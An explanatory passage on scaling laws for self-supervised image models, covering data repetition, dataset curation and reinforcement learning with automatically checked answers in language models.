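Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, compared training with and without captions on the same 2 billion web images. They trained one set of networks with DINOv2's method, which ignores captions, and another with CLIP's, which learns by matching images with their captions. They then connected each frozen image network to a language model, trained the language model on questions about images, and tested it on 16 sets of new questions.

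At 2 billion parameters, the CLIP network averaged 53.0 and the self-supervised network 50.8. But CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while the self-supervised networks kept improving and moved ahead at 5 billion. Their average score rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which is a logarithmic law for the size of the network rather than the amount of data.

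The results for data were less regular. The team trained its largest network on 1 to 8 billion images, counting repeats. Scores on questions about general knowledge and spatial details stopped rising at about 2 billion images, and scores on general questions about pictures stopped at about 4 billion. Only scores on reading text and charts kept rising up to 8 billion. The dataset had only 2 billion different images, so training beyond that point reused them, and even the scores that kept rising don't show what new images would add.

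*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, from October 2026, separates the effect of new images from that of repeated ones. Researchers at YerevaNN and Yerevan State University trained networks on random subsets of seven datasets while keeping the total number of images processed the same. They then classified each test image by finding the labelled images whose network outputs were most similar to its own.

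A network trained on a random 1.5% of a collection of 51 million satellite images reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 89.1% when trained on the whole collection. In both cases it processed 200 million images, counting repeats. It processed each picture about 270 times when trained on the subset and about four times when trained on the full collection. On ImageNet, however, removing half the pictures lowered accuracy by 4.7 points after 100 million images. On a collection of 15 million varied web photographs, training on only a quarter of the pictures made almost no difference to accuracy after 400 million images.

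Satellite collections contain many pictures of the same places, which may explain why a small subset is enough, but not why adding the other pictures makes results worse. The small subset's advantage shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers trained a classifier on the networks' outputs instead of comparing the outputs directly. They also trained each network only once.

No logarithmic law for the number of images can describe a curve that falls as images are added. The researchers therefore proposed

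accuracy = L - A/C^α - D [log(1 + U)]^β [log(1 + R)]^γ

where C is the total number of images processed, U is the number of different images among them, and R is the average number of repeats. The last term lets a smaller collection do better than a larger one. They fitted the formula to short training runs and used it to predict longer ones. It gave the best predictions on three of the seven datasets, but on ImageNet its typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 5.1 for a formula that ignored the number of different images. Neither formula is accurate enough to plan a dataset around.

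### How much the choice of images matters

The choice of images can matter more than their number. Siméoni and colleagues trained networks for the same number of steps on images chosen in different ways and got these results, in per cent.

| Training images | ImageNet | Plant and animal species | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced across subjects | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
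| Similar to chosen datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The team balanced the collection by using DINOv2 to group similar images and then sampling more evenly across the groups, so common subjects took up less of the training. This resembles the ideal selection in the long-tail explanation, where a model trains on rare concepts as often as common ones. Each of these runs processed about 820 million images, less than 5% of the original 17 billion, so a larger unselected pool would have made no difference.

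Some of the gain comes from choosing training pictures that resemble the tests. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of their images that contained charts, tables or documents, about 26 million, and trained a network on these for as long as on the full set. Its score for reading text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, while its score on general questions fell by 2.1 points. A CLIP network trained on all the images scored 36.1 for reading text and charts, but they did not train CLIP on the same selection, which might have helped it too. They used a model that had learned from text to select the images, so language had some influence on training that was supposed to be free of it.

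Careful selection isn't always better than random selection. On the satellite images, the 2026 study compared a random subset with subsets chosen by three methods, one of which balanced the subjects much like DINOv3's method. After 50 million images, all four subsets scored between 91.9% and 92.2%, and the full collection scored 90.2%. After 100 million, two of the chosen subsets had fallen slightly below the full collection, while the random subset still scored above it. Balancing probably helps most when a collection covers many subjects very unevenly, as Instagram does.

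Self-supervision can therefore replace the need for ever more labels with a need for ever more images. Unlabelled images are much cheaper than labels, but two more tenfold increases from Instagram's 17 billion would require 1.7 trillion images. Selecting images more carefully may be a more practical way to improve accuracy than collecting that many.

### Language models and answers that software can check

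The need for labels didn't hold back progress in language models, because a model can pretrain on almost anything people have written. Much of this text is unlabelled only in the sense that nobody wrote it for training, since it contains the same kinds of pairs as labelled datasets, such as questions with answers, articles with summaries and programs with comments.

Hernandez and colleagues estimated roughly how much a model can learn this way. They extended their formula to a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and calculated that pretraining on text would help it as much as training on about 370 million characters of Python, before it had trained on any Python. This estimate goes well beyond the range of their experiments, but it would explain why large models can attempt a new task after a handful of examples.

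Human demonstrations and comparisons come later and in much smaller numbers. For mathematics and programming, developers can also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model attempts a problem many times, and software compares each final answer with the known one or runs the program against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four succeed. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25. A common method rewards each attempt with its score minus the average, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for -0.25. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The problems must therefore be ones that the model solves on some attempts but not all. Pretraining makes this possible, because a model that had never learned from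 text would almost never produce a correct solution by chance.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave an early public demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a pretrained model on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This training still needs problems with reliable answers or tests, and people often have to write them. But one answer, like a rubric, can be used to grade any number of attempts. Accuracy may still grow only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each further point of accuracy would then take several times as much computing, instead of several times as many annotators.
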